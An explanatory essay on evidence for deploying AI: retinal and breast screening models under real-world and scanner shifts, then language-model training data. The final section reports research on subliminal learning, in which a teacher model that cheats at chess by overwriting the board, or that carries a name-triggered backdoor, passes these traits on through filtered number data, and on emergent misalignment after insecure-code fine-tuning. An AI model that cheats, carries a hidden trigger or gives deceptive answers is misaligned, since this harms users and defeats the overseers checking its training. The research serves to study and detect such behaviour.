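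Gulshan and colleagues had published an early sign of this in 2016. In one analysis of the American test set, they kept the ungradable images and counted them as cases for referral. Specificity fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, a drop that a hospital would have missed if it looked only at the headline figures. In this analysis, the model flagged about one in six of the images that the ophthalmologists had found readable and free of referable disease, instead of one in fifteen.

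The model should not necessarily have accepted every picture. When the model and the local graders disagreed about whether an image in the Thai archive was gradable, specialists who reviewed a sample of these images agreed with the model 71% of the time. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that human readers also differ widely, with ungradable rates from 3% to 27%, and that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. Sending these patients to a specialist is a reasonable precaution, but it costs money, and accuracy figures for gradable images don't include that cost.

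### The model in regular use

The field study ran alongside a prospective study of the model's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. In detecting vision-threatening disease, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Regional retina specialists, who reviewed every image as a safety measure, had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 95.5%. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

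This is good evidence that the model could read photographs from ordinary clinics about as well as specialists. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as for disease. The study excluded people already diagnosed with severe disease. Because specialists checked every image, it also didn't test what would happen if clinics relied on the model alone. Google was one of the study's two funders.

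The model's longest documented use has been in India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has screened patients with it in the state of Tamil Nadu. After about 600,000 people had been screened, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 photographs, each from a different patient. They had drawn the photographs at random about once a quarter between 2019 and 2023, from 45 sites and three makes of camera. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

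For severe or proliferative disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The model rated four of the 146 severe cases as only moderate, but the clinics refer moderate cases too, so every patient in the sample with severe disease qualified for referral. Even with no missed referrals among 146 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease. At that scale, a 2% miss rate would mean that the clinics failed to refer roughly 450 others.

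The accuracy figures again cover gradable images only. The model called 947 of the 4,537 photographs ungradable (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%), so it must have rejected at least 351 images that they could read. If the model had graded all 146 cases of severe disease, its four errors would give a sensitivity of 97.3%. The reported 97.0% implies that it graded only about 134, so it probably rejected about a dozen photographs of severe disease. Those patients still qualified for referral, because the clinics also refer people whose images the model cannot grade, but this rule leads to many unnecessary visits.

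The model rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that older patients more often have clouded eyes or pupils that do not open fully. Poor images were a problem even though staff took up to three photographs per eye and used drops to widen the pupils if none of the photographs was usable.

The sample also left out images on which the three graders could not reach a consensus. These were probably among the hardest, so the model's accuracy on all gradable images may be somewhat lower. Many of the authors worked for Google. The graders judged only photographs, so both they and the model would have missed disease outside the picture. Despite these limits, a random sample from actual use is much better evidence than another curated test set. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large published check of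 its kind for an approved AI device in ophthalmology.

### Seven commercial systems on veterans' images

Other retinal systems have done less well. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven that each had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere, using 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%.

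These numbers are not directly comparable with Google's. The veterans' health service refers patients with any retinopathy, even mild disease, which can be a single tiny spot. The systems also had to process every image, including the ungradable ones, which counted as cases for referral. And the first comparison used the health service's original grades, which contain errors.

Lee and colleagues therefore had experts regrade the images from 735 screening visits. On these, the health service's graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Two systems were more sensitive, at 92.7%, but less specific, and only one of the seven was statistically indistinguishable from the graders on both measures. For moderate or worse disease on gradable images, three systems matched the graders' sensitivity. The worst system missed about a quarter of the proliferative cases, which are the most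 advanced, while the graders missed none.

In Seattle, 16.2% of the screening visits produced ungradable images, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, and the systems generally did better on the Atlanta images. Staff in Atlanta had extensive training, routinely widened patients' pupils with drops and retook poor pictures. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) describes a study in which 45% of 1,052 patients needed such drops before their images were gradable. Clinics can therefore have fewer rejected images without changing the model or its training data.

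The companies took part on condition that Lee and colleagues did not reveal which system was which, and details of how most of the systems learned are not public. A hospital could not have used provenance evidence to tell the best system from the one that missed a quarter of the worst cases, but running all seven on the same patients showed the difference. The results may make the industry look better than it is, because Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies, including Google, and only five completed the study. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* suggests differences in cameras and technique as one possible cause of the poor results, and advises clinics to test any system before using it.

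### What justified trust in the Indian clinics

Google's labels contributed to the Indian result, but it is hard to say how much. A model needs reasonably accurate grades to learn from, and the experiment with single grades suggests that even a good model can look bad in a test if each image has only one grade. The choice of images probably also mattered. Aravind was one of the three Indian hospitals that supplied photographs for the original training set, so the clinics in Tamil Nadu were closer to the training data than a new hospital usually is.

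But the model was trained on the same labels when it was used in Thailand, where it rejected a fifth of the images and sent patients on unnecessary journeys. Anyone relying on the labels alone would have expected the Thai clinics to run smoothly. If a different model with undocumented training data had passed all the same tests in India, Aravind would have had nearly as much reason to use it there. The local tests are therefore the main reason to trust the model in the Indian clinics, and good labels make those tests believable.

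Several such tests were done, with varying results. Brant and colleagues list an earlier prospective study, published in 2019, in which one version of the model had sensitivities of 88.9% and 92.1% for moderate or worse disease in two groups of Indian patients. These are high, but lower than the 97.5% and 96.1% reported for the original test sets in 2016. A clinic that planned its staffing around the 2016 figures would have been somewhat too optimistic, and the local study gave a better estimate.

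The clinics also relied on the model to different degrees. At Aravind's large hospitals, ophthalmologists gave every patient a full eye examination, and at its smaller vision centres they reviewed cases remotely. Only the diabetes clinics relied on photographs and the model's grades without a full examination, so they needed the strongest evidence that the model was accurate, but Brant and colleagues' accuracy figures combine all three settings.

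Evidence of this kind also becomes less reliable over time. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, a study of Thai patients who were screened twice, found that cases were harder to diagnose the second time. The model's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% at the first screening and 90.1% at the second. One likely reason is that the first screening catches the obvious cases, which are sent for treatment, leaving subtler ones for the second. A successful screening programme may therefore cause a distribution shift by itself, and Brant and colleagues' single figure for more than four years of screening could hide a decline of this size.

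None of these studies assigned people to the model at random, as a later breast screening trial did, or compared patients' eyesight with and without it. They show that the model detects disease in photographs, and early detection is known to help, but they don't show how many people kept their sight because of the model.

Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* announces that the company is licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide six million screenings over ten years. Many of these will be outside Aravind's network, with different staff and perhaps different cameras. The 97% sensitivity found in Tamil Nadu is a good reason to try the model in a new clinic, but the clinic would still need to check how many of its own photographs the model rejects.

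## Breast screening: a scanner update and a randomised trial

The retinal model had problems when it moved to new clinics. A breast screening tool's outputs changed sharply within a single service, even though the clinics and the kinds of patients stayed the same.

Breast screening programmes X-ray large numbers of women without symptoms, and about 1% or fewer turn out to have cancer at any one visit. In Britain, two trained readers examine each woman's images, and a third usually decides if they disagree. Women whose images look suspicious return for further tests. Programmes closely monitor the share of women called back, known as the recall rate, because most recalled women are healthy. Readers are scarce, so several companies sell AI tools that could replace one of the two readers or pick out the images that need both.

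One such tool is Mia, from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies. It gives each woman's images a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a set threshold. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' scanners, and it carried the CE mark, which indicates that a device meets European Union rules. Researchers in Aberdeen ran version 2.0.1 on images that had not been used to train it, from 55,916 women who had attended screening in north-east Scotland between April 2016 and March 2019. The women already had their results, so the test did not affect their care.

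### Recall rates that jumped on different dates

Mia's AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron supplied (0.1117), it would have recalled 47.7% of the women. The screening service had recalled 5.0%.

The researchers gave Kheiron part of the data, including the outcomes, to work out a threshold for this service. The company proposed 0.2938. When the researchers applied it and tracked the recall rate on each scanner, the rate jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. A change in the women attending would be unlikely to affect the scanners one at a time, and Mia had stayed the same throughout.

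They found the explanation in the image headers, which hold the technical details a scanner stores with every image. Each jump coincided with an update of that scanner's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% with the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% with the new one. The update included several enhancements that may have altered the images.

The update did not noticeably harm the human readers' performance. The first reader's monthly recall rate was between 3.8% and 6.9% before the update and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it, and their sensitivity and specificity rose slightly. A service that judged the update by its own staff's results would have seen no reason to worry about the AI. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), which covers 28,278 American mammograms, gives another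 example of a change affecting AI and human readers differently. Higher X-ray exposure lowered the specificity of a combination of AI models but had no clear effect on radiologists, while pressing the breast harder lowered the radiologists' specificity but had no clear effect on the AI.

### Good ranking, bad decisions

An AUC of 0.95 and a recall rate of 47.7% are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score changes but the order stays the same, the AUC does not change, but the number of scores above a fixed threshold can change a great deal.

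Suppose a scanner update replaces the scores of the ten hypothetical patients from the start with their square roots. The diseased patients' scores go from 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.95, 0.89, 0.77 and 0.55. The healthy patients' scores go from 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.84, 0.63, 0.45, 0.45, 0.32 and 0.32. The patients' ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.875. But at the threshold of 0.5, the model now flags two healthy patients instead of one, and all four diseased patients instead of three. Moving the threshold to 0.71, the square root of 0.5, would restore the original decisions.

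Kheiron did much the same for the Scottish scanners. It set a threshold of 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new, so a score of 0.35 meant recall before the update but not after it. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 women whose images had not been used to set them. The table counts only cancers that routine screening had found.

| Reader | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Specificity |
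|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplied threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

The new thresholds spared 16,033 women a recall and missed 21 more cancers, or about 760 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. Somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. Even with the new thresholds, Mia's recall rate was above the 9% that the British programme accepts from its double reading. Mia did flag 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening visits after the readers have passed the images as normal. The tool could clearly detect cancer, but the supplied threshold made it unusable.

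Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), from Kheiron and Imperial College London, separated the two problems more cleanly in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They set a breast cancer model's threshold on images from Hologic scanners, then applied it to Hungarian images from an IMS Giotto scanner. They scored the decisions with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), where 0 is worthless and 1 is perfect. The index on the Giotto images was 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after the team stretched and squeezed the model's scores for those images until their distribution matched that of the Hologic scores.

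This adjustment needs no diagnoses and leaves the order of the scores essentially unchanged, so nearly all of the improvement came from restoring the threshold to the right place. But if the women at the new site really do have more cancer, forcing their scores into the old distribution will push some cancers' scores below the threshold.

The Scottish service later used a newer version of Mia with real patients in 2023, as de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. This time the service put off all changes to scanner hardware and software until the study ended. Kheiron recommended recalibrating the tool first, but there wasn't time, so the team used thresholds derived from the service's earlier images. At the threshold in live use, Mia flagged 14.6% of the women.

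That would be far too many to recall, but a flag from Mia did not by itself lead to a recall. Two readers examined every woman's images as usual. If they decided not to recall a woman whom Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her images. They reviewed 1,345 women this way and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers among the 10,889 women in the study, so the extra check added about 10%. A software fault also kept the images of 4,992 other women from ever reaching Mia, which no change of threshold could fix.

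### Google's system in the NHS

Setting Kheiron's threshold locally from the start, instead of using the supplied one from elsewhere, might not have prevented the trouble. A large British evaluation of Google's breast screening system suggests that local calibration helps but goes out of date.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that Google had chosen with some care. The images came from different countries, screening sites, scanner makers and imaging protocols. The developers compared the women in the dataset with national screening statistics and, where they could, filled gaps by adding data or adjusting the sampling.

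The team first tested the system on past images of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. They counted a cancer as missed if the reader didn't flag it and it was found up to 39 months later, which makes every reader's sensitivity lower than in most studies. Sensitivity was 54.1% for the system and 43.7% for the first human reader, while specificity was 94.3% and 95.2%. The system also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Its recall rate was 6.5%, one percentage point above the first reader's.

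Between November 2023 and February 2024, the system ran silently on new images at two of these services in London, so its outputs had no effect on patients. The team had set a separate threshold for each service using that service's older data. After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% at one service, compared with 3.8% for the first reader, and 12.3% at the other, compared with 5.3% for the first reader.

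The team then reset the thresholds using the new images, aiming for the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. At the first service, the system recalled 6.7% of women and the reader 4.7%, which met the target. At the second, the system recalled 10.0% and the reader again 4.7%, so the target was missed. The AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 on both the old and new images, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed the problem.

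Kelly and colleagues attributed the shift to new scanners, more selective human readers and a different mix of cases in the eight years between the two sets of images. In the older data, the system already recalled 10.9% of women on images from the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, against 6.3% on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia. But the Dimensions accounted for only 4% of the images, so it barely affected the overall figure. The Scottish study also used Dimensions scanners, in Aberdeen. Kheiron's list of manufacturers included Hologic, and it had calibrated Mia on the Lorad Selenia, but it had never evaluated Mia on the Dimensions.

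The London test provides little evidence about how many cancers the system would miss in current use, because it included only 73 women with cancer and interval cancers take years to appear. Kelly and colleagues therefore used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy when they reset the thresholds. This works when a shift makes a tool flag too many women, but a tool can also flag too few.

### A scanner that made cancers look harmless

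Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's commercial tool ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from Siemens, Philips and GE scanners in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The tool scores each examination from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens scanner, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. Among women with cancer found by screening, the medians were 75, 74 and 28, in the same order.

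Blum and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all three scanners together and then for each one separately. The best single threshold was 23. The table shows what happened to cancers that the radiologists had found at screening.

| Scanner | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
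|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

With a single threshold, the tool missed 12 of the 33 cancers on Philips images. The Philips scanner still seemed to give the best results, because the tool flagged only 5.0% of its images and specificity was 95.4%. A programme monitoring recall rates would have worried about the other two scanners instead. Separate thresholds reduced the total number of flagged women by almost a third and caught four of the 12 missed cancers. In the square-root example, moving the threshold fixed the problem completely because the order of the scores was intact. On the Philips images, the model also seems to have ranked the cancers less well, which no threshold can correct.

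These numbers are small, and Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure the results, which tends to make a tool look better than it is. They suspect that the tool had too little training on Philips images, although iCAD had licensed it for all three machines. An iCAD executive told them that it was trained on about six million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has published no detailed account. Better provenance evidence would have been useful, because a breakdown by scanner showing almost no Philips images would have been a good reason to test the Philips machine first.

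The result depends on which tool is paired with which scanner, and doesn't show that Philips scanners are bad for AI in general. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish images, and all three ranked cases better on Philips images than on GE ones.

Schurz and colleagues also measured the effect of applying thresholds set on one manufacturer's images to another's. Thresholds set on Philips images reduced the number of cancers detected in GE images by 13% to 33%, depending on the system. Thresholds set on GE images raised detection in Philips images by 11% to 33% but increased false positives by 63% to 442%.

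Other mismatches also did harm. False positives rose by 87% to 130% when the team set thresholds on healthy women from early years and cancer patients from later ones, and by 95% to 160% when they combined cancers in women aged 55 or under with healthy women over 55. Choosing data carefully therefore matters a lot when a clinic sets its threshold. But the data have to represent that clinic's current patients and scanners, and a developer can't supply such data in advance by curating the training set.

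### What the MASAI trial tested

The best evidence that AI can be safe in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of Transpara, a tool from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that ScreenPoint developed the tool with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and several makes of scanner. The examinations included more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy, and the company also marked cancers that were visible on earlier images but that radiologists had missed.

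This is good curation, and marking the missed cancers was especially sensible. But the makers of the other three tools describe their data in broadly similar terms. A hospital could not have told from the four descriptions which tool would recall nearly half the women in Aberdeen.

In MASAI, after each woman's images had been taken, a computer randomly assigned her to one of two ways of having them read. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other group, Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the images without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously harmless.

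Transpara never recalled anyone by itself, and at least one radiologist read every examination. The trial therefore tested radiologists and AI working together. It can't show how accurate Transpara would be alone, or how much of the result was due to the radiologists, most of whom were very experienced.

Even here, the team fitted a setting to local data. They chose the cut-off for the top 1%, a score of 9.8, based on the distribution of scores in their own screening population. ScreenPoint had designed the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, but only 7.2% of the first 40,000 women in the AI group received a 10.

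Randomisation deals with a problem common to the studies of past images. When a clinic's results improve after it adopts a tool, the cause may be the tool, but it may also be a new scanner, better staff or a different mix of patients. In MASAI, both groups attended the same four sites in the same months, and the same pool of radiologists read their images. With more than 50,000 women in each group, random assignment should have made the groups nearly identical in other respects, so a clear difference in outcomes would be due to how the images were read. This holds whatever features the model uses, because the result already includes the effects on these women of any shortcut Transpara relied on.

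### Non-inferior, which is not the same as better

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. This is a better measure of screening than the number of cancers found, because a programme can find more cancers by detecting growths that would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The trial randomised 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

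The team designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is no more than slightly worse than the old one. They decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given how much reading time the AI might save. The AI procedure counts as non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to that of the old procedure lies below 1.2.

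The counts behind the rates, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives, are 82 of 53,043 women and 93 of 52,872. The ratio is therefore 0.88. For rare events, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly:

√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the logarithmic scale gives an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, the same as the published one. The upper end is below 1.2, so the trial narrowly established non-inferiority.

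The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer nevertheless reports that AI-supported screening reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these differences could be due to chance too, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results.

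The evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger. Radiologists working with AI found 338 of the 420 cancers in their group at screening, or 80.5%. Those working without AI found 262 of the 355 in theirs, or 73.8%, and the difference was statistically significant. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, Lång and colleagues found that the AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

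But the increase in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Two randomised groups of equal size should have about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. If AI had only detected 11 cancers at screening that would otherwise have been found between screenings, sensitivity would have risen to 273 of 355, or 76.9%. The rest of the increase comes from the additional diagnoses. Many of these may be dangerous tumours that screening is meant to catch and that doctors would otherwise have found years later. Some might never have caused symptoms. Following the women through later screening rounds would help to distinguish the two kinds.

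### One version, one scanner, one reading centre

MASAI tested Transpara 1.7.0 using one model of scanner, the GE Senographe Pristina, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read the images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, states that an evaluation of this version "does not licence a claim about Transpara generally". It cites the Scottish recall rates as a reason for caution and points out that both the software version and the calibration change during a screening contract.

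It can be hard to decide whether a new version is still the same product. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a German study that used Transpara 1.7.3 without recalibrating it. According to ScreenPoint, the algorithm is the same as in 1.7.0. If so, the German study used the same model as the trial, but on new patients, possibly with different scanners, and in a different role, as a third reader.

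Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says regions face "a rather low bar to get started" because they mainly have to connect the software to their existing systems. In the ecancer article, she says clinics should use tested tools and monitor them continuously. The Scottish and London results support her advice on testing and monitoring more than her remark about the low bar, because in both places the software ran but its outputs were unusable until someone reset the threshold.

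England began a much larger trial in November 2026. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Some scanners will probably be updated during that time, so the trial may show whether the benefits persist after an update.

The harm from an update might be harder to notice in a procedure like MASAI's than it was in Aberdeen. If the update raised the scores, more women would have two readers instead of one, and the radiologists would soon notice the extra work. If it lowered them, as the Philips scanner did with a different tool in Switzerland, some women with cancer would move from two readers to one, and that reader would see a score indicating low risk. The workload would fall, the recall rate might hardly change, and the missed cancers would appear only over the next two years.

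## Language models trained on filtered text

The text used to train a large language model is much harder to oversee than a set of mammograms, where each image usually has a recorded outcome and a developer can count the images by scanner. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining it learns from a vast body of mostly web text, and then in fine-tuning it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers curate the text for both stages, and some of it now comes from other models.

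*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a filter for pretraining text, meant to remove biology material that might help someone make a weapon. The main collection held 500 billion tokens. A program first passed any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspect terms. This check alone let through 91.58% of the documents. A small text classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, could then judge the rest.

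Nobody reads most of this text. At 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens, reading 500 billion tokens without a break would take one person nearly 3,000 years. The flagged documents alone would take about 240 years if they were of average length. Fine-tuning sets are smaller but still large. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also had six existing models write nearly 15 million further documents for pretraining. People write the rules for such collections and look at samples. An attacker can therefore plant a small number of documents that bulk filtering misses.

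### A preference passed on through numbers

Even reading every line of the training text would not always reveal which traits a model will pick up from it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up a trait from another through text that has no visible connection with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small public models. They gave one model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) telling it to love an animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every answer containing anything except correctly formatted numbers. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without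 the instruction about wolves. They then asked the student 50 questions, on topics such as its favourite animal, 100 times each. When the student had the model's usual system prompt in both training and testing, up to 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, depending on the training settings, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT instead, the figure reached 97.9%.

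The filter had left no words in the number sequences. But training on thousands of odd sequences might change a model's answers regardless of which model wrote them, so the experiment needs a control. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the original one, provides a clean control. The team trained a teacher model to count the letters in a text, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student model trained on these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same 11,000 instructions, scored 26.6%. The two training sets differed only in which model had written the answers.

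The same team passed on more worrying traits through number sequences. One teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. Another teacher had a backdoor, which is a hidden rule activated by a trigger. It answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Its students did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names.

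In these two experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text. The backdoor also passed through plain number sequences, but that took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. The rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give its core in a simple form. Teacher and student start with the same parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output the student will copy depends on each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training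 step to reduce that difference changes the student's parameters by an amount δ:

δ ∝ JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore

Δ · δ ∝ |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. If the trait has altered the copied outputs at all, the student's first step points partly towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, and raising the first strengthens its preference for owls. The number it writes goes up by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 2 for each unit of the second. Training raises the teacher's first parameter by 3, so its number also goes up by 3. A student that copies the number, with a step size of 0.1, changes its parameters by 0.1 × 3 × (1, 2), or 0.3 and 0.6. Its preference for owls therefore moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, without any data about owls. In a different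 model, where the number goes down as the first parameter goes up, copying the same increase would lower the first parameter and weaken the preference.

The theorem covers only a first small step, so it doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving towards the teacher over a long training run, or that the copied outputs reveal much of the trait. Zhang and Chen tested both limits on small image classifiers, using a set-up that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also analyses. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that nobody trains. The student learns to copy those extra outputs and sees only random noise. Zhang and Chen's students still recognised digits nearly as well as their teachers, unless training had moved the teacher too far from the starting point.

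They then gave the teacher a hidden fault, confusing trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and trained the student to copy only the teacher's ordinary outputs for digits. Convolutional networks, a standard type for images, passed on almost none of the fault, while a narrow, simpler network passed on about 41% of it.

Results from language models mostly fit the theorem too. *Beyond Owls* used letter-counting data from a Qwen model to train Nemotron, a model from another family. Nemotron scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly, so it was able to learn the task.

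However, the teacher and student do not strictly need a shared start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students were more likely to name the target animal than any control was, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and had read their pretraining text in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain among them of 0.8 points. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

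The effect is fragile in other ways. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, the student's preference for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed its usual system prompt at test time. The preference also disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all parameters, so the adapter can't be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to one direction in the model's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding this direction to the original model had no effect on its preferences, and students didn't pick up those four preferences either.

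### Looking for the hidden trait

A curator inspecting the number sequences would find little evidence of the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues used other language models to examine their data, and that none of their methods identified the trait. No single statistic seems to reveal it either. Shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the order mattered. But when Tang and colleagues preserved only how often each number came first in an answer, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia.

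*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a more promising method, which runs the original model on the training examples to search for the system prompt that would make them most probable. In theory, the best such prompt is the one the teacher had. The method found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven common search methods never did. It also worked on some data that had failed to pass the trait to a student. The main tests used teachers that got their trait from a prompt, which makes the trait easier to express as a prompt.

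In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on harmless prompts still picked up harmful tendencies from a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful or deceptive answers. This happened even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for its words. They conclude that safe training of this kind depends on the teacher's behaviour as well as the content of the data. A record of which model wrote a text can therefore matter more than a careful reading of it.

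### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without warning of them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This is called emergent misalignment. A reviewer who knew computer security could have found the flaws in the examples, but would have had no reason to predict such broad effects.

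*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original team saw no such effect from training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Training on code was therefore not the cause by itself, and the apparent purpose of the flawed code seemed to matter. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

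Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in all four of its models: two versions of GPT and two Qwen models with over 200 billion parameters. This is consistent with a link between the effect and model size.

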